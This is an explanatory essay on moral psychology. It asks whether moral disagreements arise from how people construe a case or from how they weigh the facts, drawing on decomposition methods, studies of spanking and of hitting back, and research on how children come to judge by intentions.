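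Some researchers prefer to split the gap into two parts, which means adding the interaction to either construal or weight. If we value the difference in construal at A's weight, construal explains 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 of the gap, or 60%. If we value it at B's weight, construal explains 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or 40%. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how much A's judgment would fall if its members saw only as much harm as B's members do, and the second is how much B's would rise if its members saw as much as A's do. The claim that construal "explains 60% of the gap" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states whose weight they used.

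Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca-Blinder method have the same aim but give the same results only in special circumstances. The calculation here is of the Oaxaca-Blinder type, which takes its weights from a regression.

The decomposition still has the product problem if the groups use the harm scale differently. Suppose B's answers are accurate, but A's members exaggerate and report a 6 when they see only 4 points of harm. Their judgment of 5.4 then implies a weight of 5.4 ÷ 4 = 1.35, and the whole gap between the groups comes from weight. If A's members understate the harm and report a 6 when they see 9 points, their weight is 5.4 ÷ 9 = 0.6, the same as B's, and the whole gap comes from construal. The questionnaire answers are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. Replacing the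 scale from "no harm" to "extreme harm" with questions that have natural units, such as how many days the child will be in pain, would reduce this problem.

How much of the gap counts as weight or threshold also depends on where the harm scale starts. If we relabel the scale to run from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, everyone's answers go up by one point, though nobody's opinion has changed. A's average becomes 7 and B's becomes 5. The weight part grows to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and an offsetting difference of −0.3 appears between the threshold terms. The construal part is still 1.2 and the interaction is still 0.6, so relabelling doesn't affect the test of the construal thesis, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the groups differ in their weights or their thresholds.

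### How measurement error imitates a difference in values

People's answers about how much harm they see are never perfectly accurate. Someone may misread the question, hesitate between a 5 and a 6, or answer differently on another day. In a regression, this noise doesn't average out even in a large study, and the result can look just like a moral difference between groups.

Suppose everyone gives harm a weight of 1 and has the same threshold, but members of group A actually see 2 points more harm than members of group B. Their judgments will differ by 2 points, entirely because of construal. Suppose also that the question about harm has a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in answers within each group comes from real differences in what people see and the rest is noise. Unusually high answers tend to include some upward noise, so people who answer one point above their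 group's average will see, on average, only 0.7 points more harm than the group's average member. Their judgments will also be only 0.7 points harsher on average, so a regression that controls for group membership will estimate the weight on harm as 0.7.

The groups' average answers still differ by 2, since the noise cancels out in the averages. So the regression attributes 1.4 points of the gap (0.7 × 2) to construal and leaves 0.6 unexplained. A researcher who doesn't know about the noise might wrongly conclude that members of group A would be harsher even if they saw the same harm.

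Recruiting more people makes this worse in one respect, because the residual stays at about 0.6 while the researcher becomes more certain that it isn't zero. Asking several questions about harm and averaging the answers shrinks the residual. If two questions have independent noise and equal reliability, their average has a reliability of about 0.82, and the residual falls to about 0.35. With four such questions, it falls to about 0.19. A researcher who knows the reliability can also correct the estimated weight by dividing it by the reliability, since 0.7 ÷ 0.7 gives the true weight of 1.

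Noise can also make two groups appear to have different weights. If everyone's true weight is 1, but the answers have a reliability of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, separate regressions will give weights of 0.9 and 0.6. The second group will seem to care less about harm because its members answered the question less consistently.

Random day-to-day noise in the moral judgments is less harmful. It makes the regression's predictions less accurate but doesn't shift the estimated weight.

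Non-random errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose both groups see the same harm, but members of A have a higher threshold term and so judge more harshly. If people then adjust their reports of harm to fit their verdicts, A's members will also report more harm. The regression may attribute the whole gap in judgments to construal, even though construal caused none of it. So whether a study finds a residual doesn't settle whether the groups differ in values.

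### When the picture changes the weights

All of these methods assume that a person's construal can change while their weights stay the same. *Construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, casts doubt on this. In this theory, "construal" means how abstractly someone represents an event. People think about distant events more abstractly, in terms of general features and goals, and about close events more concretely, in terms of details and means. The theory holds that people give more weight to abstract features when they think abstractly, and to concrete details when they think concretely.

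Eyal, Liberman and Trope applied this idea to moral judgment in 2008. They argued that moral principles are abstract and that excuses usually depend on details, so they predicted that people would judge distant acts more extremely than close ones. In one of their stories, a brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and keep it secret. People would mostly see incest from a distance, but up close they would also consider the contraception, which might make them more lenient. The researchers found the predicted effect in Israeli participants.

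In *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) tried to build on this result but repeatedly found the reverse. In their first experiment, students at Northwestern University wrote down either *why* they would stay healthy, which encourages abstract thinking, or *how* they would do it, which encourages concrete thinking. In what they thought was a separate study, they then judged four acts: the incest, a family eating a dog that a car had killed, a woman cutting up an old flag for cleaning rags, and a student cheating in an exam. Later experiments used other acts or another way of encouraging abstract thinking. Higher numbers in the table mean harsher judgments of bad acts and more favourable judgments of good ones. The scales differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

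| Task before judging | Acts judged | Students | After abstract thinking | After concrete thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why or how to stay healthy | Incest, dog, flag, cheating | 34 | 2.55 | 3.67 |
| Why or how to stay healthy | Two misdeeds from student life | 46 | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Why or how to stay healthy | Two good deeds | 32 | 4.03 | 4.75 |
| Naming categories or examples of animals | Incest, dog, flag, cheating | 42 | 2.64 | 3.45 |

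Concrete thinking led to more extreme judgments every time. Gong and Medin then repeated one of the original experiments with 36 students, who imagined the acts happening either tomorrow or in a year. They report that the students judged the acts for tomorrow more harshly, again the opposite of the 2008 result. However, the averages they print are 3.48 for next year and 2.04 for tomorrow, on a scale where higher means harsher, so by those figures the students judged the acts for next year more harshly. Either the averages or the written description must be wrong, which makes this experiment weaker evidence than the other four.

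Eyal also tried to repeat two of Gong and Medin's experiments in Israel. One found a difference in the same direction as theirs, but it wasn't statistically reliable, and the other found little effect. Other researchers' results also conflict. Gong and Medin mention one study in which people judged distant failures to help others more harshly, and another with four comparisons in which abstract thinking made people more lenient. Because the experiments are small and the results inconsistent, it isn't clear which way abstract thinking moves moral judgments, or whether it moves them in a consistent direction.

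It is also unclear whether these effects, if real, come from construal or weight. The students in each experiment read the same stories, so the stated facts didn't differ. Gong and Medin suggest that people who think concretely may imagine an act more vividly, which would be a change in construal. They also suggest that students at Northwestern may have regarded the mitigating details as poor excuses, which would be a difference in weight. When students in the second experiment recalled the stories, those who had thought concretely used more concrete language. This suggests that the students pictured the stories differently, but the scoring measured how abstract their words were, not which facts they had in mind. A student could reach the same verdict by forgetting about the contraception or by remembering it and giving it no weight.

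The construal thesis could still be true even if abstraction changes the weights, as the theory claims. Suppose everyone who pictures a spanking in detail sees 6 points of harm and gives harm a weight of 0.9, while everyone who thinks of it in general terms sees 4 points and gives harm a weight of 0.6. People who interpret the spanking the same way will then reach the same verdict, as the thesis requires. But if members of group A picture it in detail and members of group B think of it in general terms, the decomposition will still attribute 1.2 points of the gap between the groups to weight and 0.6 to the interaction.

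Giving one group the other's construal could show whether B's lower weight depends on how they picture the case. If members of B learn only that the harm is 6 and keep thinking about the spanking in general terms, their judgment should rise from 2.4 to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. If the lower weight comes from thinking in general terms, then reading A's full description and picturing the spanking in the same detail should raise their judgment to 5.4. But if the lower weight is part of B's moral outlook and doesn't depend on how they picture the case, their judgment should stop at 3.6 even with the full description.

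## Do different factual beliefs produce different moral judgments?

If people disagree morally because they hold different factual beliefs, changing those beliefs should change their moral judgments. Wainryb (1991), in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, asked whether people would judge an act differently if they held the opposite factual belief about it. She and the psychologist Elliot Turiel hold that many moral differences come from informational assumptions, such as whether spanking teaches a child anything. The construal thesis attributes all moral differences to how people interpret a situation, so it would be hard to defend if even Wainryb and Turiel's weaker claim were false.

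### Moral rules and conventions

The idea belongs to *social domain theory*, which Turiel began to develop in the 1970s. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg and the psychologist Jean Piaget had thought that young children treat all rules alike, as commands that adults enforce. Turiel suspected that even small children distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, he tested this by telling children about a misdeed and asking a series of questions:

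- Was it wrong?
- Would it still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it?
- Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
- Why was it wrong?

Turiel classes a child's judgment as moral if the child says an act is wrong everywhere, even if the principal allows it, as with pushing someone off a swing. He classes it as conventional if the child says the act is wrong only where a rule forbids it, as with wearing pyjamas to school. Most children drew this distinction by age four. They usually explained the moral cases by the harm done, and the conventional ones by rules, authority or what people expect.

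Turiel's explanation of these results suggests that informational assumptions affect moral judgments. He thinks a child who watches one classmate hit another perceives that it hurt, and concludes from this that it was wrong. If perceived harm produces the judgment, people who perceive different harms should judge differently.

But the test only sorts judgments into kinds and can't show whether people give harm the same weight. Anna and Ben could both say that hitting is wrong in every school, whatever the principal says, and still disagree about whether a good reason excuses it.

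Critics such as Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt object that people in many non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral violations than Turiel's theory allows. A defender of the theory could reply that these people see harms that outsiders overlook. For example, a family may believe that breaking a food taboo makes a dead relative suffer. The reply works only if this belief leads the family to condemn breaking the taboo, but they may have learned the taboo first and the reason for it later.

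Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture*, also objects to explaining moral differences by culture alone. She argues that people within a culture often disagree about what its practices mean, and that those with little power may resent norms that others defend. Comparing two countries' average judgments would not show these disagreements. But she adds that people also disagree about which of their concerns should come first. That sounds like a difference in how much weight they give each concern, so her account seems to leave room for moral disagreements that no factual belief explains.

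### Supposing the opposite

*When it's okay to hit* (Baxley, Karaduman and colleagues, 2022) cites Wainryb's 1991 study as evidence that judgments about force vary with what people assume it does to the victim. This does not establish whether such assumptions caused the original disagreements.

In the version of the example where Anna and Ben both see 4 points of harm and 4 of benefit, only their weights differ. Anna weights harm at 1.5 and benefit at 0.25, while Ben weights them at 0.5 and 0.75, so she scores the spanking 5 and he scores it −1. When an interviewer asks Anna to suppose that spanking does no harm, her score falls to −1. When the interviewer asks Ben to suppose that it does 8 points of harm, his score rises to 1. Both have reversed their verdicts, although their original disagreement did not come from different factual beliefs.

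People who keep their verdict are the evidence against the full thesis, but their answers are also hard to interpret. Suppose instead that Anna and Ben both give harm a weight of 1 and benefit a weight of 0.5, and that Anna sees 6 points of harm and 2 of benefit while Ben sees the reverse. The interviewer asks each to adopt the other's belief about the benefit only. Ben's score rises from −1 to 1, so he now calls the spanking wrong. Anna's falls from 5 to 3, so she still calls it wrong. She keeps her verdict because she still sees more harm than Ben does, even though her values may appear to outweigh the facts. Her answer would count against the thesis only if the interviewer had asked her to adopt all of Ben's relevant beliefs.

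The order of the questions may also make people look more stubborn than they are. Participants in a study of this kind give their own verdict before they consider the opposite belief. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* suggests that information may have less effect when it arrives after a decision, because people tend to stick with what they have decided, pay less attention to information that doesn't fit their first impression, and adjust their first estimate too little. According to the review *Imaginative Thought*, most people resist changing a moral judgment even when they hear reasons against it. Researchers could measure how much of this resistance comes from the order by giving a separate group the reversed fact at the start.

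Some people change their moral judgments for no apparent reason when asked the same question again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants who changed a rating between the first and second sittings were more likely than others to change it again in the third, and few of the changes seemed to come from further thought or discussion. So when a study asks participants to suppose a new fact, some of those who change their answer would have changed it anyway. To estimate how many, the researcher needs people who answer the question twice with the same facts.

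It also matters whether the interviewer reverses the fact or only what the person in the story believes. Supposing that spanking really does keep children off the road changes its benefit, while supposing that the father believes it does changes his intentions. In the second case, Anna may judge him more gently while remaining sure that he is mistaken. This distinction matters whenever someone judges a practice from another culture, because an outsider can learn what people believe about the practice without coming to believe it. Tolerance in such cases may mean only that the outsider is excusing an honest mistake.

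Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991), in *Judging social issues*, extended this research to abortion, homosexuality and incest, where it is often difficult to say which beliefs are factual. The most relevant belief about abortion seems to be when life begins, but "life", like "person", can already express a moral judgment. If a study found that beliefs about when life begins closely predicted judgments of abortion, we would still need to know whether the participants were making a biological claim.

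The role of factual beliefs is clearer for incest, which some people may condemn because they expect harm to any children. In the story Eyal and colleagues used, a brother and sister use two forms of contraception, which largely removes that harm. Someone who still condemns the siblings might expect other damage, such as regret or a ruined family, or might object to incest whatever its effects. To find out which, an interviewer would have to convince the participant that none of the harms they expect would happen.

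### Beliefs that suit the verdict

Factual beliefs and moral judgments could also match because people adopt whatever facts suit them, as Smyth suspects. Scott (2020), in a dissertation on how parents find and judge information about spanking, found signs of this. Parents who favoured spanking were more likely to choose search terms about its benefits and then follow links to websites that recommended it. They also put less trust in excerpts from statements on physical discipline by the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Psychological Association.

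If a survey shows that supporters of spanking believe it works, this may be partly because they sought out people who say so. Their support could still have started from a belief, such as that their own parents' spankings did them good. Scott's results show how parents can protect an attitude they already hold, but not where that attitude came from. Most parents in the study viewed the experts' statements favourably.

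Changing what parents read avoids some of this difficulty. Fowler, Stevenson and Becker (2018), in *Effects of Religiosity and Informational Interventions on Spanking Support*, gave parents a summary of the dangers of spanking. It reduced support only among parents who habitually spanked their children. This counts against the idea that people simply reject facts that don't suit them, since these parents would then have been the hardest to persuade. The others may have known about the dangers already, or may have supported spanking so little that their ratings could hardly fall further.

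This gives some support to the view that information matters, but it comes from a brief conference abstract that gives no figures for the size of the effect or how many parents remained in favour. Parents who have just read about the dangers of spanking may also realise which answer the researchers expect. The original disagreement between parents who spank and parents who don't might still have come from religion, which Fowler and colleagues also linked to more favourable ratings.

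### When is it all right to hit back?

Learning one new fact about a situation can greatly change people's moral judgments. Nucci and Turiel (2009), in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, asked children and adolescents aged about 7 to 17 whether someone who has been hit may hit back. At every age, at least half said the victim had a right to hit back in self-defence. When the attacker was described as a child who could not control his or her emotions, at least 90% at every age said that hitting back would be wrong and that the victim should get away or find help.

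The added fact could affect judgments by changing how participants interpret the situation, because an attacker who can't control himself seems to mean less harm. It could also make participants sympathise with him and so give his pain more weight. Nucci and Turiel chose the descriptions to affect how much empathy participants would feel.

Baxley and colleagues measured one part of participants' interpretations, how they thought the victim felt. They told preschoolers and university students in Turkey and the United States about a child who bumps another child, pulls them to the ground, hits them with a stuffed animal, or throws a rubber ball at them. In some stories the act is unprovoked. In others the children are fighting over a toy, the first child is responding to an attack, or both are playing a rough game. After each story, an interviewer asked whether the act was okay and how the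 victim felt. The table gives the percentage of "okay" answers.

| What came before the act | 19 Turkish preschoolers | 53 Turkish adults | 47 US preschoolers | 40 US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unprovoked) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Conflict over a toy | 3 | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| An attack (self-defence) | 24 | 35 | 8 | 51 |
| Rough play | 8 | 66 | 16 | 60 |

(The text of the paper gives figures for some of these cells that differ by up to 3 percentage points.) Nearly everyone condemned unprovoked force. Adults in both countries made large exceptions for play and self-defence, while preschoolers made much smaller ones. The Turkish preschoolers are a weak basis for comparison because the pandemic stopped the researchers from recruiting more than 19.

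Participants were also more likely to accept the act if they thought that the victim felt neutral or good afterwards.

| Percentage who said the act was okay | Victim felt neutral or good | Victim felt bad |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish preschoolers | 45 | 6 |
| Turkish adults | 69 | 20 |
| US preschoolers | 19 | 8 |
| US adults | 56 | 27 |

Baxley and colleagues conclude that when one person perceives harm and another does not, their judgments tend to differ accordingly. That qualified claim seems right, since the link remained after they took into account which kind of story participants were judging. But a table like this can't establish that perceived feelings caused a third of the variation. Participants said whether the act was okay before they said how the victim felt, so those who had just defended the act had a reason to report a happier victim.

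Beliefs about the victim's feelings also fail to explain many moral judgments. American adults who thought the victim felt fine still condemned the act 44% of the time, and Turkish adults did so 31% of the time. Many adults also accepted acts that they thought had upset someone. Turkish adults accepted 66% of the acts in rough play but thought the victim felt neutral or good in only 37% of them, so in at least 29% of cases they accepted the act while believing the victim felt bad. The figures for American adults, 60% and 31%, give the same minimum. When Americans explained why force in play was okay, they mostly mentioned the rules of the game or the players' consent, which are also part of how people interpret a situation.

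The self-defence stories are more of a problem for the construal thesis, because American adults split almost evenly over them. Those who condemned hitting back often said that the child could have done something else. But when the interviewers asked, participants named a non-aggressive alternative in 92% of the self-defence cases. Since they accepted the act in 51% of cases, they must have accepted it in at least 43% while knowing of an alternative, and condemned it in at least 41% while knowing of one. People who agreed that the child had another option were therefore still divided about equally. They may have construed the case differently by disagreeing about whether that option would have worked. For example, one person might think that calling a teacher would have stopped the next blow, while another thinks help would have come too late. The interviewers didn't ask about this, so the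 split could come from construal, weight or threshold.

Among Turkish adults, men said the act was okay in 40% of cases and women in 23%, a gap of 17 points. Men were also less likely to think that the victim felt bad (76% of cases against 87%). Among all Turkish adults, acceptance was 49 points higher when they thought the victim did not feel bad (69% against 20%). The 11-point difference in perceived feelings should therefore account for about 0.11 × 49 = 5.4 points, or a third of the gap. This calculation is a rough version of the decomposition that economists use for pay gaps.

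That third may be too high, because part of the 49 points comes from the stories about play, in which people saw happier victims but also had other reasons to accept the act. Or it may be too low, because sorting all feelings into "bad" and "not bad" is a crude measure of perceived harm. Among the Americans, men were again more accepting than women (45% to 29%), with no reliable difference in how they thought the victim felt, but the sample included only seven men.

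When the interviewers asked American preschoolers to imagine that all the teachers had said the act was okay, acceptance rose from 11% to 36%. Permission made no reliable difference to American adults. The preschoolers' shift seems to be a problem for Turiel's theory, since a teacher's permission shouldn't matter if children condemn hitting because it hurts. Baxley and colleagues suggest that the children may have inferred from the permission that the act wasn't very harmful. This is plausible, but the interviewers asked about the victim's feelings only before they mentioned the teachers, so nobody knows whether the children changed their minds about how the victim felt.

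### The same child as victim and perpetrator

Stories like these give participants most of the information they need. Wainryb and colleagues point out that in an ordinary quarrel, nobody tells children whether Tommy pushed Amy off the swing on purpose. They have to work that out themselves, and may not even think about it. The researchers expected a child's role in the quarrel to affect what the child noticed.

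Researchers asked 112 children, from preschoolers to 16-year-olds, to describe a time when another child had hurt them and a time when they had hurt another child. Both kinds of account were equally long and detailed and described similar harmful behaviour. As victims, the children concentrated on their own experience and told a fairly coherent story. As perpetrators, they told less coherent stories that moved back and forth between their own experience and the other child's. Most children judged the act negatively when they were the victim, but nearly half judged it positively or gave a mixed verdict when they were the perpetrator. Children of all ages interpreted conflicts differently in the two roles.

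Because the same children gave both accounts, the difference can't come from one group having stricter morals than another. Wainryb and colleagues also found that the children's judgments were related to how they interpreted the conflicts. This is some of the better evidence that interpretation matters outside the laboratory, where no experimenter supplies the facts.

But the two accounts described different events, which the children chose themselves. A boy who has hurt other children several times may prefer to talk about the time when he had an excuse. His milder verdict would be correct by the standards he applies to everyone, and would tell us little about how his role affected what he saw. His role could also change how he weighs the facts. He might admit that he hurt his friend as badly as someone once hurt him, and still give his own reasons more weight.

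If researchers interviewed both children from the same quarrel, the children would be judging the same events. Asking each child to judge the quarrel as the other described it would help show whether they differed in what they saw or in how they weighed it.

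## What changes with age, the reading of a case or the weights?

In 1932, Piaget reported that young children think it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose, while older children think the opposite. Many researchers have since found that children rely less on outcomes and more on intentions as they grow up. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) call the growing role of intent "beyond dispute", but psychologists still disagree about what causes it.

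Suppose a five-year-old and a ten-year-old judge the same two stains. The large one, made by accident, does 8 points of damage. The small one does 1, but the child who made it acted with 8 points of ill will. The ten-year-old gives damage and ill will a weight of 1 each, so the accident scores 8 and the deliberate stain 9. If the five-year-old uses the same weights but doesn't notice the ill will, the scores are 8 and 1. If the five-year-old notices it but gives it a weight of only 0.25, the scores are 8 and 3. The five-year-old condemns the accident more either way, but only the difference in weights contradicts the construal thesis. The five-year-old might also have answered a different question from the one the researcher meant, such as how bad the stain is.

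Piaget's own explanation is mostly about weights. He thought that small children learn what is wrong from what adults punish, which tends to be visible damage. He thought they begin to judge by intentions once they are used to cooperating with other children and seeing things from their point of view.

### Weights estimated from children's ratings

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologists Leon and Surber studied how children combine intention and damage when they judge a story. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, cite this research as evidence that children's ratings follow Anderson's averaging model and that the weights children give to intentions and consequences change with age.

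This is not direct evidence that young children give intent less weight. Dixon and Moore admit in a footnote that their own experiment, which varied the same two features, doesn't get around the product problem. If a five-year-old's ratings hardly change when a good intention becomes a bad one, the child may not care about intentions, may see little difference between these two, or may think the question is about the damage. Weights estimated in this way can't distinguish among these explanations.

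Anderson's method requires stories that mention only the intention or only the damage. Dixon and Moore included five such stories but used them only to check that the averaging model fitted.

### Judging as a mother would

Dixon and Moore wanted to know whether children understand that two people can disagree because they have different information or because they weigh the same information differently. They told 48 children stories about a boy who empties his toy box onto the floor. He does it to tidy his room, to make a mess or out of curiosity, and he either finds some lost money or breaks a lamp. In some stories his mother overhears his plan and sees the result, and in others she knows only his plan or only the result. Each child rated how good or bad the boy was, then how good or bad his mother would think he was.

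A child who understands that people can have different information should ignore the boy's plan when asked to rate him as a mother who didn't hear it would. When the mother knows everything the child knows, any difference between the child's own rating and the one given as the mother has to come from how the child thinks she uses the information. Dixon and Moore sorted the children by whether they understood that people can differ in what they know and in how they use it.

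| How the child judged for the mother | Preschool (about 5) | Second grade (about 8) | Fifth grade (about 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most more harshly overall | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| With less weight on intention, whatever she knew | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| With different weights, and without what she didn't know | 0 | 7 | 10 |

No preschooler reliably left out what the mother didn't know, but five already expected her to care less than they did about the boy's intention. Earlier researchers had concluded that children understand differences in information first. Dixon and Moore found the opposite order, and suggest it makes sense because children constantly deal with adults who have seen the same things they have and still disagree with them.

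The children in these five preschoolers' group didn't rate the boy more harshly overall when they judged for his mother, so the five weren't just applying a rule that mothers are strict. But they may have thought she would interpret the situation differently, since a mother who overhears her son say he wants to tidy up might not believe him.

The experiment is good evidence that some five-year-olds can imagine someone weighing the same facts differently. It is weaker evidence about how they reach their own verdicts. In the two groups that changed the weights for the mother, the boy's intention also affected the children's own ratings more than in the other groups. The children heard what he intended in every story, but Dixon and Moore report no check that they had taken it in, so the other children may have missed the intention or cared less about it.

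The table also shows that an average for an age group can be misleading. At age eight, some children used the most sophisticated strategy and others the simplest, so the group's average wouldn't describe any of them, as Dixon and Moore point out.

### What the child thinks the question is

In one story psychologists have used to study the shift, Ethan wants to make his friend happy by giving him a puppy. The shopkeeper puts a tarantula in the gift box by mistake, and the friend is terrified. In the companion story, Chris wants to give his friend a tarantula but gives him a puppy instead. Helwig, Zelazo and colleagues asked children and adults about these boys and similar characters. Nearly everyone, including the adults, called the well-meant accident bad and the failed attempt to cause harm good.

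*The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, by Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, describes an earlier study that changed the question participants were asked. The original question was whether it was okay for the character to do what he did, for instance to give a friend a puppy. The new one was whether the character was good, bad or just okay. With the new question, the older children and adults reversed their answers and judged almost entirely by intention, while children aged four and five relied about equally on intention and outcome.

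Adults know that Ethan meant well and care about it, so the original question must have led them to evaluate the gift instead of the boy. It probably did the same to the children, so their answers to it are poor evidence that they give intentions little weight. But when everyone answered the new question, the younger children still relied on outcomes more than adults did, so the wording doesn't explain the whole difference.

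A question about punishment can also be ambiguous. A child who says that a well-meaning character should get into trouble may be thinking of what parents would do if they found a broken lamp and didn't know how it broke. Nobes and colleagues tested this by asking whether the parents should tell the character off if they found out what he or she had been trying to do. In their second experiment, participants then changed 65 of the 85 punishment judgments that had followed the outcome, although the question also reminded them of the intention and hinted that it mattered.

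### Intentions that children miss or forget

Nobes and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much of the remaining reliance on outcomes came from misunderstanding. Both used the gift stories and a pair of stories about a girl who tries either to stroke or to hit a pet. In the first, 75 children and adults had to say what had happened, why it had happened and what the character had been trying to do just before they judged, and the interviewer corrected any mistakes. The second, with 99 other participants, used stories that also explained how careful the character had been, because children might otherwise blame Ethan for not checking the box.

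Participants rated from 0 to 2 how much trouble each character should get into. The table gives the average rating for failed attempts to harm minus the average rating for accidents, so a larger number means intention had more effect.

| Version of the stories | Effect of intention on punishment |
|---|---|
| Earlier study with the new question about the character | 0.33 |
| First experiment: reminder of the intention | 0.58 |
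| Second experiment: reminder, plus the character's care | 0.78 |

The increase from 0.58 to 0.78 could be due to chance, but the increase from 0.33 to 0.78 is unlikely to be. So some of what looked like a low weight on intention was a difference in how people interpreted the case. But these changes affected people of all ages about equally, so they don't explain why children judge differently from adults. They also didn't reliably change ratings of how good or bad the character was.

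The reminders didn't always work, though. In the first experiment, four- and five-year-olds were asked about the character's intention immediately after judging punishment, and they got it wrong after about a quarter of their outcome-based judgments. In the second, children aged four to six said the character had been careless in about a third of their answers, right after the story had stressed the opposite. The interviewers corrected these children but probably didn't convince all of them.

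Misunderstanding could therefore explain part of the remaining difference between children and adults, but probably not all of it. In about three-quarters of those outcome-based judgments, the child still had the intention right. Presumed carelessness also can't explain why a child would let off someone who had tried to hurt a pet.

Researchers can also test the role of misunderstanding by comparing children who grasp what a character believes with children who don't. Killen and colleagues did this with a story about a boy who, while helping his teacher clear the tables, throws away a paper bag without knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. Ochoa, Rodini and Moses report in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* that children who didn't understand the boy's false belief were more likely to think he meant to do something bad and to want him punished.

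The construal thesis predicts this result. It also predicts the result of a study by Wainryb and Ford, which Jambon and Smetana describe in *Moral Complexity in Middle Childhood*. In the study, a teacher who believes that girls need more food than boys shares it out unequally. Children aged five and seven understood that the teacher might believe this and were more likely to excuse the unfairness than three-year-olds, who didn't understand it. However, children who understand other people's beliefs also tend to be older and more mature in other ways, which could explain some of their leniency.

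Ochoa and colleagues tested whether children who understand a character's false belief also take it into account when they judge the character. In their second study, 109 children aged four and five and 42 adults heard about a character who plans to please a friend with a kitten in a box. While the character is away, the kitten leaves and a skunk climbs in. In other versions, the character wants to upset the friend with a skunk but hands over a kitten instead. Participants said what the character was trying to do and thought was in the box, then chose between a timeout, a treat and nothing for the character.

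Children who correctly identified the character's belief also tended to recognise whether the character meant well. Unlike adults, though, they didn't reliably give more timeouts to characters who meant harm. Failing to recognise the intention can't fully explain this, so these children may have given it less weight than adults do, or may have understood the choice between a timeout and a treat differently. The evidence that they gave it less weight isn't strong. Only 30 four-year-olds and 31 five-year-olds identified the belief correctly, and each child heard about only well-meaning or only ill-meaning characters, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of intention.

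The children's explanations suggest that both the reading of the case and the weights matter. Children who had misunderstood the character's belief mentioned what the character thought or wanted in 39% of their explanations, but most of these remarks didn't fit the story. Some said that a well-meaning character "did something mean". These children seemed to be judging by outcome but may have been punishing an intention they had imagined. Children who had understood the belief were usually accurate when they mentioned the character's mind, but 22% of their explanations referred to the outcome, compared with none of the adults'.

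In an earlier study by Ochoa and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds did punish ill-meaning characters more when those characters knew what was in the box. The researchers take this as evidence that children this age already understand how intent affects what a person deserves. But in those stories the ill-meaning characters also upset their friends and the well-meaning ones pleased them, so a child who looked only at the outcome would have answered the same way.

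### Why naughtiness and punishment come apart

Cushman and colleagues read short stories to 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. In one, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and accidentally breaks his mother's mirror. In another, a boy throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The interviewer asked what the boy had wanted to happen and whether it had happened, then whether he was naughty and whether he should be punished. The researchers left out a child's responses to any story whose facts the child had got wrong, which removed 28% of the four-year-olds' responses but only 2% of the eight-year-olds'.

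The remaining children understood what the boy wanted, yet the younger ones condemned accidents much more often than the older ones did. Cushman and colleagues based this comparison on the first story each child heard, because hearing one story affected answers to the next. The result rules out the simplest version of the idea that young children overlook the intention. But the interviewer didn't ask whether the boy had been careless, and young children may have assumed he was.

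Judgments of failed attempts fit this possibility quite well. In first stories, about 70% of children at every age condemned failed attempts. If children gave more weight to intent as they grew up, we would expect older children to condemn failed attempts more often than younger ones. If instead they stop assuming that every accident comes from carelessness, only their judgments of accidents should change.

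Cushman and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which young children react automatically to bad outcomes and to recognisably bad acts, such as throwing a ball at a mirror. They therefore condemn an accident because of its outcome and an attempt because of the act. On this account, intention affects judgments from early on, but an innocent intention excuses someone only later, when children form a concept of wrongness based on what a person meant to do.

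Cushman and colleagues' main argument is that children's judgments about naughtiness and punishment increasingly differ with age. Counting only each child's first answer, 34% of those asked about naughtiness after an accident said yes, compared with 53% of those asked about punishment. After a failed attempt, 77% said yes about naughtiness and 56% about punishment. The sum of these two differences was zero at age four, 26 percentage points at five and 46 at eight. They argue that a better understanding of other minds should have affected both kinds of judgment equally, so something about the children's moral concepts must have changed too.

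This argument is weaker than it looks, because a change in construal can make judgments of naughtiness and punishment diverge if the two use different weights. As an invented example, suppose that children of all ages give fault (ill will or carelessness) a weight of 1 and damage a weight of 0.2 when judging naughtiness, but weights of 0.5 and 0.7 when judging punishment.

| What the child sees | Naughtiness | Punishment |
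|---|---|---|
| Accident, with presumed carelessness (fault 6, damage 6) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Accident, with no carelessness (fault 0, damage 6) | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Failed attempt (fault 6, damage 0) | 6 | 3 |

After an accident, a four-year-old who presumes carelessness gives the same score for naughtiness and punishment, while an eight-year-old who doesn't presume it gives scores 3 points apart, even though both use the same weights.

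But these weights also imply that, at every age, children should call a boy who tried to break a mirror more naughty than punishable. The four-year-olds showed no such gap when Cushman and colleagues combined both kinds of story. This suggests that the weights change, at least between ages four and five. This evidence depends on the age group that found the task hardest, though including the excluded answers changed the four-year-olds' percentages by less than 4 points.

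The order of the questions provides better evidence. When the interviewer asked about punishment first, 52% of children wanted to punish the boy who had caused an accident, compared with 30% when the interviewer asked about naughtiness first. Asking about punishment first had almost no effect on judgments of naughtiness (24%, against 27% when naughtiness came first). All the children had just answered the same questions about what the boy wanted and did, so the naughtiness question seems to have made them give his innocent intention more weight. It could also have made them reconsider whether he was careless, but it gave them no new facts about that.

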